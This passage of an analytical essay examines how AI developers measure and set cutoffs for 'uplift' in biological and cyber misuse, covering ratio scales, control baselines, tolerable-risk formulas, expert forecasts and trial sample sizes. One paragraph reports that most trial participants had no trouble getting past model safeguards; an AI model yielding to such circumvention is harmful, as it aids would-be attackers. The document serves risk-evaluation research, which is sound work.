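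Which scale is more useful depends on what else is known. Readers can multiply the ratio by the rate at which attacks succeed without AI, if they know it, or the difference by the number of people who will try. A small gain in points can still be a serious risk, because 3 more successes with a weapon that kills thousands would be terrible. Those successes would not count under the rule that Gupta and colleagues used at Amazon, which requires a gain of at least 10% of the scale.

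When the control group does well, the ratio can be small even though the absolute gain is large. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz, 2026) reports the laboratory trial with 153 novices. On the cell culture task, 55.3% of people succeeded with the internet and 68.8% with a model. The ratio is only 1.2×, but the gain is 13.5 percentage points, and the failure rate was 30% lower with a model. The gain is large enough for Amazon's rule but narrowly misses the 5% significance level that the rule also requires.

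The table applies Anthropic's 2.8× cutoff and Amazon's 10-point minimum to several results. Neither company wrote its cutoff for all of these tests, so the verdicts only illustrate how much the scale matters.

| Test | Study | Without model | With model | Ratio | Over 2.8×? | Gain in points | At least 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack planning, Opus 4 | Anthropic | 25% | 63% | 2.5× | No | 38 | Yes |
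| Harder test | Invented | 2% | 5% | 2.5× | No | 3 | No |
| Virology exam | Zhang and colleagues | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4× | Yes | 23 | Yes |
| Human pathogens exam | Zhang and colleagues | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0× | Yes | 31 | Yes |
| Cell culture in the laboratory | Hong and colleagues | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2× | No | 13.5 | Yes |

The choice of scale can even change the order of the results. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as larger on the pathogens exam than on the virology exam, which is true in points, but the virology exam has the higher ratio.

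None of these scales turns a test score into a chance of success. The 63% in the Opus 4 trial is an average mark for written plans, and every participant had at least one critical failure. If any one of these failures would be enough to stop a real attack, the model did not raise the chance of success, which was zero in both groups.

Gains on separate steps can also multiply. Suppose a task has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a model raises each chance to 70%. The ratio on any one step is 1.4×, but if the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five rises from 3% to 17%, a ratio of more than 5×. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with a model had higher success rates on four of the five laboratory tasks, but 5.2% of them completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of people with the internet. Those percentages represent about four and five people,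 so the trial is weak evidence on whether small gains multiply.

### Where the ratio breaks down

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a ratio as the main measure of uplift, U = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of people working with AI and H is the performance of people working without it. The ratio is easy to interpret because a value of 1 means no change. It also has no units, so they argue that it allows comparisons between tests that measure quite different things.

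The second advantage is limited, because a regulator who set the same ratio for every test would be setting a different standard for each. In their own list of published trials, Opus 4 has a ratio of 2.5 for planning and 1.82 for a different virology task. Sonnet 3.7's ratio for planning was 2.1 before Deloitte revised its rubric and 1.5 after.

A ratio also depends on how many easy points a test contains. Suppose that 16 of the control group's 25 points in the Opus 4 trial came from items that everybody got right. Without those items, the two scores would be 9 and 47, and the ratio would rise from 2.5× to 5.2×, even though the participants' knowledge and the 38-point gain would be unchanged.

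The problem becomes extreme when the control group scores close to zero. If people with the model score 5%, a control score of 1% gives a ratio of 5×, and a control score of 0.1% gives 50×. If the control score is zero, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as U = ∞. They call it a "novel-capability flag", which warrants the highest level of scrutiny because the model has made a person able to do something they couldn't do before.

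This is sensible for the case they describe, a novice who could not have done the task alone. But a zero in a trial doesn't show that the task was impossible unaided. If 1 person in 20 could manage it unaided, a control group of eight would have no successes about two times in three. A model that raised the average from 0% to 1% would also trigger the flag. Evaluators who see the flag should therefore look at what people achieved with the model before deciding how worried to be.

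At the other end of the scale, the ratio has a ceiling. If the best possible score is 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the control score. The control score in the Opus 4 trial was 25%, which would cap the ratio at 4× and may have put Anthropic's 5× line out of reach.

The card's alternative threshold is a "raw uplift" of 0.8, a term it does not define. If it means the difference between the two scores, this threshold was also out of reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. On that reading, both thresholds become reachable only when the control group scores 20% or less. At exactly 20%, a perfect score meets both, since 100% is five times 20% and 80 points above it. Perhaps the analysts expected a control score of about 20%, though Ho and Berg's reading of "raw uplift" would also make the two thresholds agree.

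The 100% ceiling on scores could eventually make Anthropic's lower threshold ineffective as well. Once a control group scores more than about 36%, no model can exceed 2.8× that score, so a rule that accepts any uplift up to 2.8× will accept every model. This could happen without any change to the threshold if the control group gets better at the test.

Evaluators can avoid this by making the test harder. They can also use the odds ratio, which has no ceiling. A rise from 25% to 63% gives an odds ratio of 5.1, and a rise from 25% to 90% gives 27. But odds make much less sense for average marks on a plan than for chances of success or shares of questions answered correctly. Readers also tend to mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of the scores themselves, and the phrase "4.16× more accurate" makes that mistake easy.

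### Which tools does the control group get?

Anthropic measured success for Opus 4 relative to "tools available in 2023", and OpenAI's threshold for help to novices is relative to the tools of 2021. For Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Gupta and colleagues list the baseline as "textbooks, internet, existing AI". The three companies could test the same model and disagree about whether it gave any uplift, because a model that greatly improves on the tools of 2021 may barely improve on existing AI.

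*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many other thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether the people in the comparison already use AI. The meaning of "uplift" also varies. According to the same guidelines, OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it is referring to a change in performance between versions of a model.

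Evaluators can't give a control group the internet as it was in 2021, so in practice they offer today's internet and forbid AI. This has become harder now that search engines show AI summaries. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid these summaries. They could track the use of models on their own platform, but they couldn't rule out that someone had used one elsewhere. If people in a control group use AI, their scores will probably rise and the model under test will seem to add less.

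The Opus 4 trial shows what happens when AI is part of the baseline. Measured against the Sonnet 4 group's 42% instead of the internet-only score, Opus 4's uplift falls from 2.5× to 1.5×. (The 1.5× is only an illustration. Anthropic released the two models together, and the version of Sonnet 4 in the trial was an earlier one that was probably less capable.)

If developers compare each new model only with those already available, a large rise in risk can go unnoticed. Suppose people without AI score 10%, and five successive releases each raise the score by half, to 15%, 23%, 34%, 51% and 76%. Each release shows an uplift of only 1.5× over the one before, but people now score 7.6 times as much as they would without AI. Competition can also hide the rise, because if three companies release equally capable models in the same month, each can truthfully claim that its model adds almost nothing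 to what the other two offer.

The moving baseline is still useful because it measures what one release adds. If anyone can download an equally capable model, an attacker loses little when a developer holds its own model back, and strict filters would burden biologists for very little extra safety. Against a fixed baseline of 2021 tools, all ordinary models will eventually show large uplift as they improve, and the test will no longer help a developer tell which of them need more protection than others.

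The case for the moving baseline depends on whether an attacker could actually use the alternative. A model with openly published weights will stay available, since nobody can recall the copies. A competitor's hosted model may not, because the competitor can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards. Such safeguards may not have been much of an obstacle in 2025, when 89.6% of the participants with models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. But those participants were working on test questions and computing exercises, and an attacker would have to ask for help that is more obviously dangerous.

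It is also somewhat circular for several companies to use one another's models as the baseline. Each can argue that stronger safeguards would achieve nothing while the others' models remain available. If they all accept that argument, none strengthens its safeguards, and the models stay available.

A trial with three groups could measure both quantities. One group would have the internet without AI, another the best model already available, and the third the new model. Comparing the new model with the internet gives the total effect of AI so far, and comparing it with the existing model gives the effect of the release. Anthropic's trial was close to this design, with Sonnet 4 as the existing model. A developer could then set one cutoff for the total effect and another for the effect of each release, so that small increases could not add up to a large one without crossing a cutoff.

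### Whose uplift counts?

Comparing average scores can hide the person who poses the most risk. Suppose ten people each score 25% without a model. If one model raises all of them to 35%, the ratio is 1.4×. If another model leaves nine of them at 25% and raises the tenth to 100%, the average is 32.5% and the ratio is only 1.3×. Only the second model helped someone produce a complete plan, yet it looks safer when judged by the ratio.

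Vaccaro and colleagues observe that studies of ordinary work measure the average improvement for typical users, whereas studies of misuse should consider the worst case, a determined attacker. They recommend that trials vary the factors most likely to increase uplift, such as practice with the model, better tools and repeated use. Their ratio can be calculated with either average or best performance.

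If evaluators compare only the best participants, the result depends on group size, because the top score tends to rise with the number of people tested. The best of 100 people with the model will usually beat the best of 10 without it, even if the model is useless. The groups would have to be equal in size, and with 8–10 people in each, as in the Opus 4 trial, the result would still depend on one person per group. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues showed the average for the top half of performers alongside the average for everyone.

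It is also useful to compare assisted participants with the model working alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift trial to do so. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often outperformed novices who were using them. On the LAB-Bench biology exam, for example, a model alone scored 60.5%, while the assisted novices averaged 42.2%. The novices' uplift therefore partly reflected how well they used the models, and an attacker with more practice using them could gain more.

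Measured uplift also depends on whether the participants are novices or experts. Gupta and colleagues excluded experts from their trial partly on the grounds that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect. This is doubtful when there is a comparable control group, because expertise raises scores in both groups. Expertise would often make the uplift ratio smaller. If an expert scores 60% unaided, a perfect score with AI help is only about 1.7 times as high.

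Their other, better reason is that most safety frameworks focus on whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, which excludes experts. But this holds only for thresholds about novices. When Anthropic tested Opus 4, its next threshold up concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes, and a trial with novices could not have ruled out such help. Anthropic instead relied on harder biology tasks and on specialists who tested whether the model could help experts.

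Comparing novices with experts can mislead as well. On the virology exam, Zhang and colleagues' novices averaged 27.7% with models, while experts with only the internet averaged 22.2%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per task, and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The result therefore doesn't show that the novices would have beaten experts who had the same amount of time. It is still worrying, because an attacker would probably have plenty of time.

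## Can a cutoff be derived from tolerable risk?

An uplift ratio measures the size of an effect but doesn't set a cutoff. In principle, a developer can derive one by stating how much extra risk of harm it would tolerate, building a risk model, and solving for the uplift at which the extra risk reaches that limit.

### Solving for the uplift

Suppose that people make N attempts a year at some kind of attack, and that each attempt has a probability s of succeeding without the AI model. The expected number of successes is N·s a year. If the AI model multiplies the chance of success by U, the expected number becomes N·s·U, so the model adds N·s·(U − 1). Let T be the largest addition that anyone is prepared to tolerate. Setting the addition equal to T and rearranging gives the cutoff:

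U* = 1 + T/(N·s)

With 10 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.01 a year, or one a century. If the tolerable increase is 0.02 a year (one extra success every fifty years), the cutoff is 1 + 0.02/0.01, or 3×. With 30 attempts a year, the cutoff falls to about 1.7×, because the same uplift produces more extra successes when there are more attempts.

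The cutoff depends just as heavily on s. With 10 attempts, a success rate of 1% would lower it to 1.2×, and a rate of 0.01% would raise it to 21×. A developer can avoid this problem by setting the cutoff in percentage points, because the tolerable gain in the chance of success is T/N, which requires an estimate of N but not of s. In the first example, the tolerable gain is 0.2 percentage points, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%.

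U is also a multiplier on real attacks, which no trial measures. A developer that compares a trial's uplift ratio with U* assumes that the trial's tasks and participants represent the attack and the attackers. The formula also assumes that every attacker uses the AI model. If only half of the 10 attackers did, the cutoff would be 5×.

### When the model changes more than success

An AI model might also tempt more people to try, or make each success deadlier. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, allow for all three effects. They multiply attempts, success probability and harm per success with AI, then subtract the same product without it. If the model multiplies attempts by a and harm by b, the cutoff for uplift in success becomes:

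U* = (1 + T/(N·s))/(a·b)

Here T is still measured in successes of the original severity. In the example with the 3× cutoff, if a model doubles the number of attempts, the cutoff falls to 1.5×. If each success also does 50% more harm, the cutoff falls to 1×, and any increase in the success rate would exceed the limit. A model could also exceed the limit without improving anyone's chance of success, if it led enough new people to try.

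The number of attempts probably rises with the chance of success, since people are more willing to start a project they expect to finish. If attempts rose in proportion to the chance of success, the risk would grow with the square of U, and the 3× cutoff would fall to about 1.7×.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled the risk that an individual or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. He found a strong interaction between the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work and the share who would try. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the share who could do the work, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only the share who would try, to one in a million. When he raised both, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

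An increase in the harm caused by each success can matter even more. In one of Righetti's scenarios, AI helps with laboratory work and planning, and the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1.05%. In another, AI also helps find more dangerous viruses. The chance rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. An uplift trial that counts successes would miss most of that difference.

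### What other industries tolerate

T has to be chosen rather than discovered, and industries that already use numerical risk limits are a natural place to look for a value. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several of these limits.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
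| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable; 1 in a million acceptable |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion a year unacceptable; 1 in 100 billion acceptable |

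Where there are two limits, many industries require a risk that falls between them to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The limits differ widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the British authority accepts a level of risk a thousand times higher than the level the Swiss authority rejects. Some of the difference is due to what each limit covers, since a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than a limit for a whole country's lorries. But Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Others looked at everyday risks that people already accept, such as driving. Few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The maritime industry did, taking its ratio of acceptable deaths to benefits from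 aviation and using company revenue to measure the benefits. This measure would work badly for AI if much of the benefit is scientific progress that isn't reflected in a developer's revenue.

Copying a limit would also drastically change the formula's result. Suppose that each successful attack in the first example would kill 1,000 people. The tolerance of 0.02 a year is then 200 times the level that Britain calls unacceptable for moving dangerous substances. Setting T to the British figure of 1 in 10,000 a year lowers the cutoff from 3× to 1.01×, which in practice allows no uplift.

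The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some experts at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris doubted the comparison with these industries, because AI systems are new, keep changing, have little accident history, and are used for almost everything. Others at the meeting replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a fair point, but no test can measure how many people want to start an epidemic, whereas a reactor's designers can at least test its pumps and valves.

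### Risk thresholds behind capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company define risk thresholds, use them to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it decides what to do. They consider risk thresholds better in principle because they refer to the harm that society cares about. But nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably, and evaluators can measure capabilities with much less uncertainty.

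A common unit such as expected deaths would let a company hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard, whereas separate capability thresholds may permit very different amounts of harm. Fixing the limit before estimating the risk also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever estimate it gets is acceptable. Since a risk threshold does not prescribe particular safeguards, companies can look for cheaper or better ones.

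The risk threshold is supposed to inform the decision without settling it. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that appears to permit too much risk if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability is very beneficial. These exceptions are realistic given the quality of the estimates, but a company that wants to release a model could use either one to justify ignoring an estimate above the limit.

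In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought that developers were mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. That doesn't seem to have changed much. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established standards usually base their criteria on explicit methods for setting a tolerable level of risk, while AI developers mostly go straight to capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 10% on whether it expresses its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. So developers have mostly adopted the compromise without its first step, which is to set a tolerable level of risk.

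### Expert forecasts of biological risk

Several groups have tried to estimate the missing numbers for biology by asking people who might know. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached various capabilities.

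While Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was still under way, the institute ran another survey, about the trial's likely results and the risk of an outbreak. It repeated the survey once the forecasters had learned the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Righetti took a different approach and built his estimate from six quantities:

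- the number of people in each of three groups (laboratory biologists with PhDs, science graduates, and others)
- the share who could do the laboratory work
- the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles, including the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attempt would turn into an epidemic
- the number of people who would die if it did

He drew on past cases, comparisons with other crimes, interviews and surveys. Six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the model and gave their own estimates.

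| Source | Yearly chance before | Capability assumed | Yearly chance after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.3% | AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 5× |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | 0.3% | 25% of novices with AI succeed in the laboratory trial, against 5% without | 0.7% | 2.3× |
| Righetti | 0.15% | 10 points more science graduates succeed in a harder laboratory trial, and AI helps them write satisfactory plans | 1.0% | 7× |
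| Righetti's reviewers, median | 0.1% | As above | 0.6% | 6× |

The rows cover slightly different events. The institute's surveys include any large epidemic that humans cause, and the second explicitly includes laboratory accidents, while Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by lone actors, with a lower minimum of 10,000 deaths. The medians are still surprisingly close. In every row, the median for present risk is at most a few in a thousand per year, and in most rows it is around 1% if AI gave substantial help.

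The individual forecasts behind the medians vary widely. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the present risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. If society would tolerate an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, and we treat each forecast as the baseline N·s, the median forecast of 0.3% gives a cutoff of 1.3×, the lower quartile gives 21×, and the upper quartile gives 1.1×. This calculation is rough because the baseline includes some accidents, which an AI model wouldn't multiply in the same way. Anthropic's lines at 2.8× and 5× both fall inside that range, as would almost any other cutoff a developer might pick.

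The same survey is useful for the narrower question of how a trial result translates into risk. The forecasters thought that a fivefold advantage in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of an outbreak. That makes sense if much of the present risk comes from accidents and from people who are already skilled. On those figures, a developer whose formula allowed a 2.3-fold increase in risk could set its trial cutoff at 5×. A trial cutoff of 2.3× would be about twice as strict as the developer intended.

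Righetti's model contains a similar gap. When AI becomes a capable laboratory and planning coach, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the people who gain this ability have less training, and he assumes that such people are less likely to try.

We can also work backwards from his figures to a cutoff. In his scenario, a gain of 10 percentage points in the laboratory goes with about 0.9 points of extra yearly risk. If the relation were a straight line, which it surely isn't, a gain of about one point would use up a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. The trial by Hong and colleagues could not reliably detect a gain of 13.5 points on a single task, so a cutoff derived this way might be far too small for any affordable trial to detect.

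These forecasts may be unreliable. In the institute's first study, most experts did not expect AI to match the best virology team on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. By the median expert's figures, the risk should then have been about 1.5% a year, yet forecasters in the later survey, which began in August 2025 at the earliest, still gave a median of 0.3%. The two surveys had different panels, so the gap does not show that any individual was inconsistent. But either the later group had decided that the virology test is a poor guide to real danger, or people do not stick closely to their conditional forecasts once the condition is met.

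The forecasters also overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of them would complete all the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. After seeing the results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

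Safeguards outside the AI model can also move the cutoff. In the first study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against manipulation and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Better screening lowers s for everyone, so a higher uplift ratio can stay within the same tolerance.

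### From test scores to cyber losses

Cybercrime is a better testing ground because it happens every day and causes measurable financial losses. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a small pilot for the research organisation SaferAI. They told security experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of developing and deploying working malware without AI. They showed the experts five exercises of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and asked how likely the group would be to succeed if each exercise were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve.

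The experts' answers link test scores to probabilities, which other methods don't do. The estimated probability rose to 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. A developer willing to tolerate at most 40% could in principle use this link to derive a score cutoff. But only seven experts answered every question, the researchers discarded two people's answers because of misunderstandings, and the rest disagreed widely. The study also covered only one of the six steps in an attack.

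Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended the idea to whole attacks. They choose a scenario and break it into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of getting through every step, and the damage from a success. They estimate these first without AI and then with a model at given test scores, asking experts for a range as well as a best guess. A computer draws values from those ranges many thousands of times and multiplies each set together, which gives a spread of possible losses. They aim to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above some level, there is 90% confidence that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion.

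*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Seven of the models showed more risk with the AI of the time than without it. No single factor dominated, as AI increased the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage in different mixtures. The simple formula lets only the chance of success change, so it would have set the cutoff too high in at least some of these cases. The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and less about probabilities.

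Nine human experts estimated the AI effects for only one of the nine risk models. For the rest, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human checked for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the language models' risk estimates were lower than the humans' and expressed less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

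Anterola and colleagues then looked for common minimum thresholds for all companies. They used an estimate of $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime without AI, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. If the tolerable increase were $10 billion a year, the cutoff would be 1.02× using the $500 billion estimate and 1.6× using the FBI figure.

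Both cutoffs are low, as they should be, because cybercrime is already so common. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A single uplift ratio for every kind of harm would be too lax for common harms or too strict for rare ones.

Anterola and colleagues also adjust for how a developer releases a model. Access through a public service counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and openly published weights can count as more because anyone can remove the safeguards. Whether a test score is tolerable can therefore depend on the form of release. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber inputs as their own illustrative guesses, except for the anchors for losses, which come from outside sources. They applied the same method to biology and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any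 number.

### Are numbers this uncertain worth having?

Critics of these calculations first question the base rates, because public records miss plots that police stopped quietly or plotters gave up. Righetti mentions one poison for which public records suggest about 0.3 attempts a year in the United States, while some specialists believe the true figure is above 10. In one survey, estimates of the share of science graduates who would try to start an epidemic in a given year ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million.

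Failed plots that stayed secret matter little to the ratio formula. Counting them would raise N and lower s, but the formula uses only the product of the two, which is the rate of successful attacks. A mass-casualty attack that succeeds is hard to hide. If there had been none of a given kind in 30 years, the underlying rate would probably be below about 0.1 a year, and with a tolerance of 0.02 the cutoff would be at least 1.2×. A cautious developer could use that as a floor. Secret failures do matter for a cutoff in percentage points, which depends on N alone. The past record also can't show how many new people would try once AI had made success more likely.

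Disagreement among experts is harder to work around. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts moved much closer together once people had seen the trial results and one another's answers. The evidence may have persuaded them, or they may just have disliked being outliers. It is also unclear whose forecasts to prefer. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial results put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, close to the overall median. Righetti's reviewers broadly agreed with him, but they had read his draft first. Even so, their uncertainty spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

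A figure such as 1.05% a year can also look far more reliable than it is. Koessler and colleagues worry that a company could exploit the uncertainty to produce the low estimate it wants, and that the calculation would make that estimate seem plausible. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors estimate different steps so that no single person can control the total. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are still better than words. A prediction of ten times the damage can be proved wrong, which is hardly possible with a prediction that risk will rise "significantly". Two experts who give numbers can also find the step on which they disagree. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes a similar argument and proposes Bayesian networks, which link the separate probabilities so that new evidence about one updates the others.

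This defence is convincing for cybercrime, where a tenfold rise in losses would be visible within a year or two. It is weaker for epidemics, because a century of observation might not distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. The numbers are still useful for exposing bad arguments. If someone proposes a 5× cutoff, we can ask what baseline and tolerance would produce it, and the answer may be hard to defend.

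Data cannot settle the choice of T. It depends on the value of a life, the weight given to future generations, how much benefit justifies how much danger, and whether to err on the side of caution when the estimates are poor. Participants at the Paris meeting warned that a precise probability can hide these judgements. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators are the most legitimate people to make them, and the OECD's summary adds that civil society, academics and the public should take part. Agreement will be difficult to reach. But companies already accept some level of risk each time they release a model, and without an explicit choice of T, that level goes unstated.

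Letting each company set its own T also has a practical problem, because the risks add up. If five developers each allow themselves 0.02 extra successes a year, the public faces 0.1 in total. American rocket-launch regulators faced a small version of this problem. They had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. Someone has to add up the risks from all AI developers in the same way, and no single developer is in a position to do that.

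## How far can random error move a result?

Developers compare a cutoff with a measurement, and measurements vary. Claude Opus 4's uplift ratio was 2.53×, based on a small group of participants. With different participants, the ratio would probably have been different, and it might have been above 2.8×, the level up to which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable.

### What "± 13%" could mean

The average scores in the Opus 4 planning trial were 25% ± 13% without the model and 63% ± 13% with it. Anthropic does not define the "±" in its account of the trial. It could be a standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically fall from the average, or a standard error, which measures how far the average would typically move if someone repeated the trial with new people. It could also be a 95% margin of error, which is about twice the standard error.

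The choice matters because group averages vary less than individual scores do. The standard error of a group's average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people in the group. The groups had 8–10 people. If we assume nine, a standard deviation of 13 points gives a standard error of 13/3, or about 4.3 points.

An interval for the ratio takes one more step. If m₁ and m₀ are the averages with and without the model, and SE₁ and SE₀ are their standard errors, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly:

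√[(SE₁/m₁)² + (SE₀/m₀)²]

With standard errors of 4.3 points, this comes to 0.19. Converted back from logarithms, the 95% interval runs from about 1.7× to 3.6×, which is the ratio divided and multiplied by 1.44. The table repeats the calculation for the other readings and for Claude Sonnet 4, using the rounded averages.

| If "±" is a | Opus 4 (2.53×) | Sonnet 4 (1.70×) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.7–3.6× | 1.1–2.5× |
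| 95% margin of error | 1.4–4.4× | 0.9–3.0× |
| Standard error | 0.8–7.5× | 0.5–5.3× |

If "±" is a standard deviation, the Opus 4 interval includes 2.8× but not 5×, so the true ratio could have been above the line for acceptable risk but was probably below the line for significant added risk. Even if the true ratio was 2.53×, a repeat of the trial would have given a result above 2.8× about three times in ten. If "±" is a standard error, the interval includes both lines and 1×, so the trial could not establish whether Opus 4 helped people at all.

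The standard-error reading is the least likely of the three. In the system card for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic reported a similar trial in which two groups using the model averaged 50% ± 21% and 57% ± 20%. For groups of eight or more, standard errors that large would require individual scores to vary more than they can on a scale from 0 to 100%. If those groups were about as large as the ones in the Claude 4 trial, and "±" had the same meaning in both cards, it was probably a standard deviation or a 95% margin. On either reading, the Claude 4 trial gives much better grounds for treating Sonnet 4 as below 2.8× than for treating Opus 4 that way.

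Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because an error of 4.3 points is about a sixth of the control average but only a fifteenth of the Opus 4 average. The ratio would have been 3.0× if the control group had averaged 21%, and 2.2× if it had averaged 29%. A developer with money for a few more participants should therefore put most of them in the control group. A few more would not have been enough in this trial, which would have needed more than 100 people in each group for a result of 2.53× to exclude 2.8×, even if "±" is a standard deviation.

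Tests that a model takes alone have the same problem, but adding runs costs far less than recruiting people. Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7 on a programming task, removing near-duplicate entries from a file, with a cutoff of a 20% success rate. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 runs, or 13%, which Anthropic described as below the cutoff but close to it. The 95% interval is about 5% to 30%, so the true rate could have been on either side of the cutoff. If the model had kept succeeding at the same rate, about 150 runs would have put the whole interval below 20%. More runs would not show whether the model was equally weak at other programming tasks.

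### How many people does a trial need?

The power of a trial is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers in many fields accept 80%, which means missing one such effect in five. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that this is too low for safety, where a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a 5× effect.

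The number of people needed depends heavily on how often the control group succeeds. Let p₀ be the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it. For 95% power and the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 1.645 from the power. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the control group completed the core sequence of tasks. A 5× effect would raise that to 33%, and the formula gives:

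n = 13.0 × (0.062 + 0.221) / 0.264² ≈ 53

A 2.8× effect would raise the success rate only to 18.5%, and the number of people needed rises to about 196 per group. This is because the gap between the two success rates is less than half as wide, and the required group size depends on the square of that gap. These figures are slightly optimistic because the formula works poorly when only three or four people in a group succeed.

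A stricter significance level increases the required sample size further. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% level for new causal claims because many published findings have failed to replicate. At that level, a trial would need about 81 people per group to detect a 5× effect and about 299 to detect a 2.8× effect.

Researchers also have to guess the control group's success rate before they start. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of people to succeed with the internet and 40.4% with a model, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. But the tasks proved much harder than their pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. They later calculated that their power was about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3, which correspond to uplift of about 1.9× and 2.7× from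 a starting rate of 6.6%. The study therefore had about a two-in-three chance of missing a model that nearly doubled the success rate.

### What the laboratory trials can rule out

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them. The ratio of the completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher rate.

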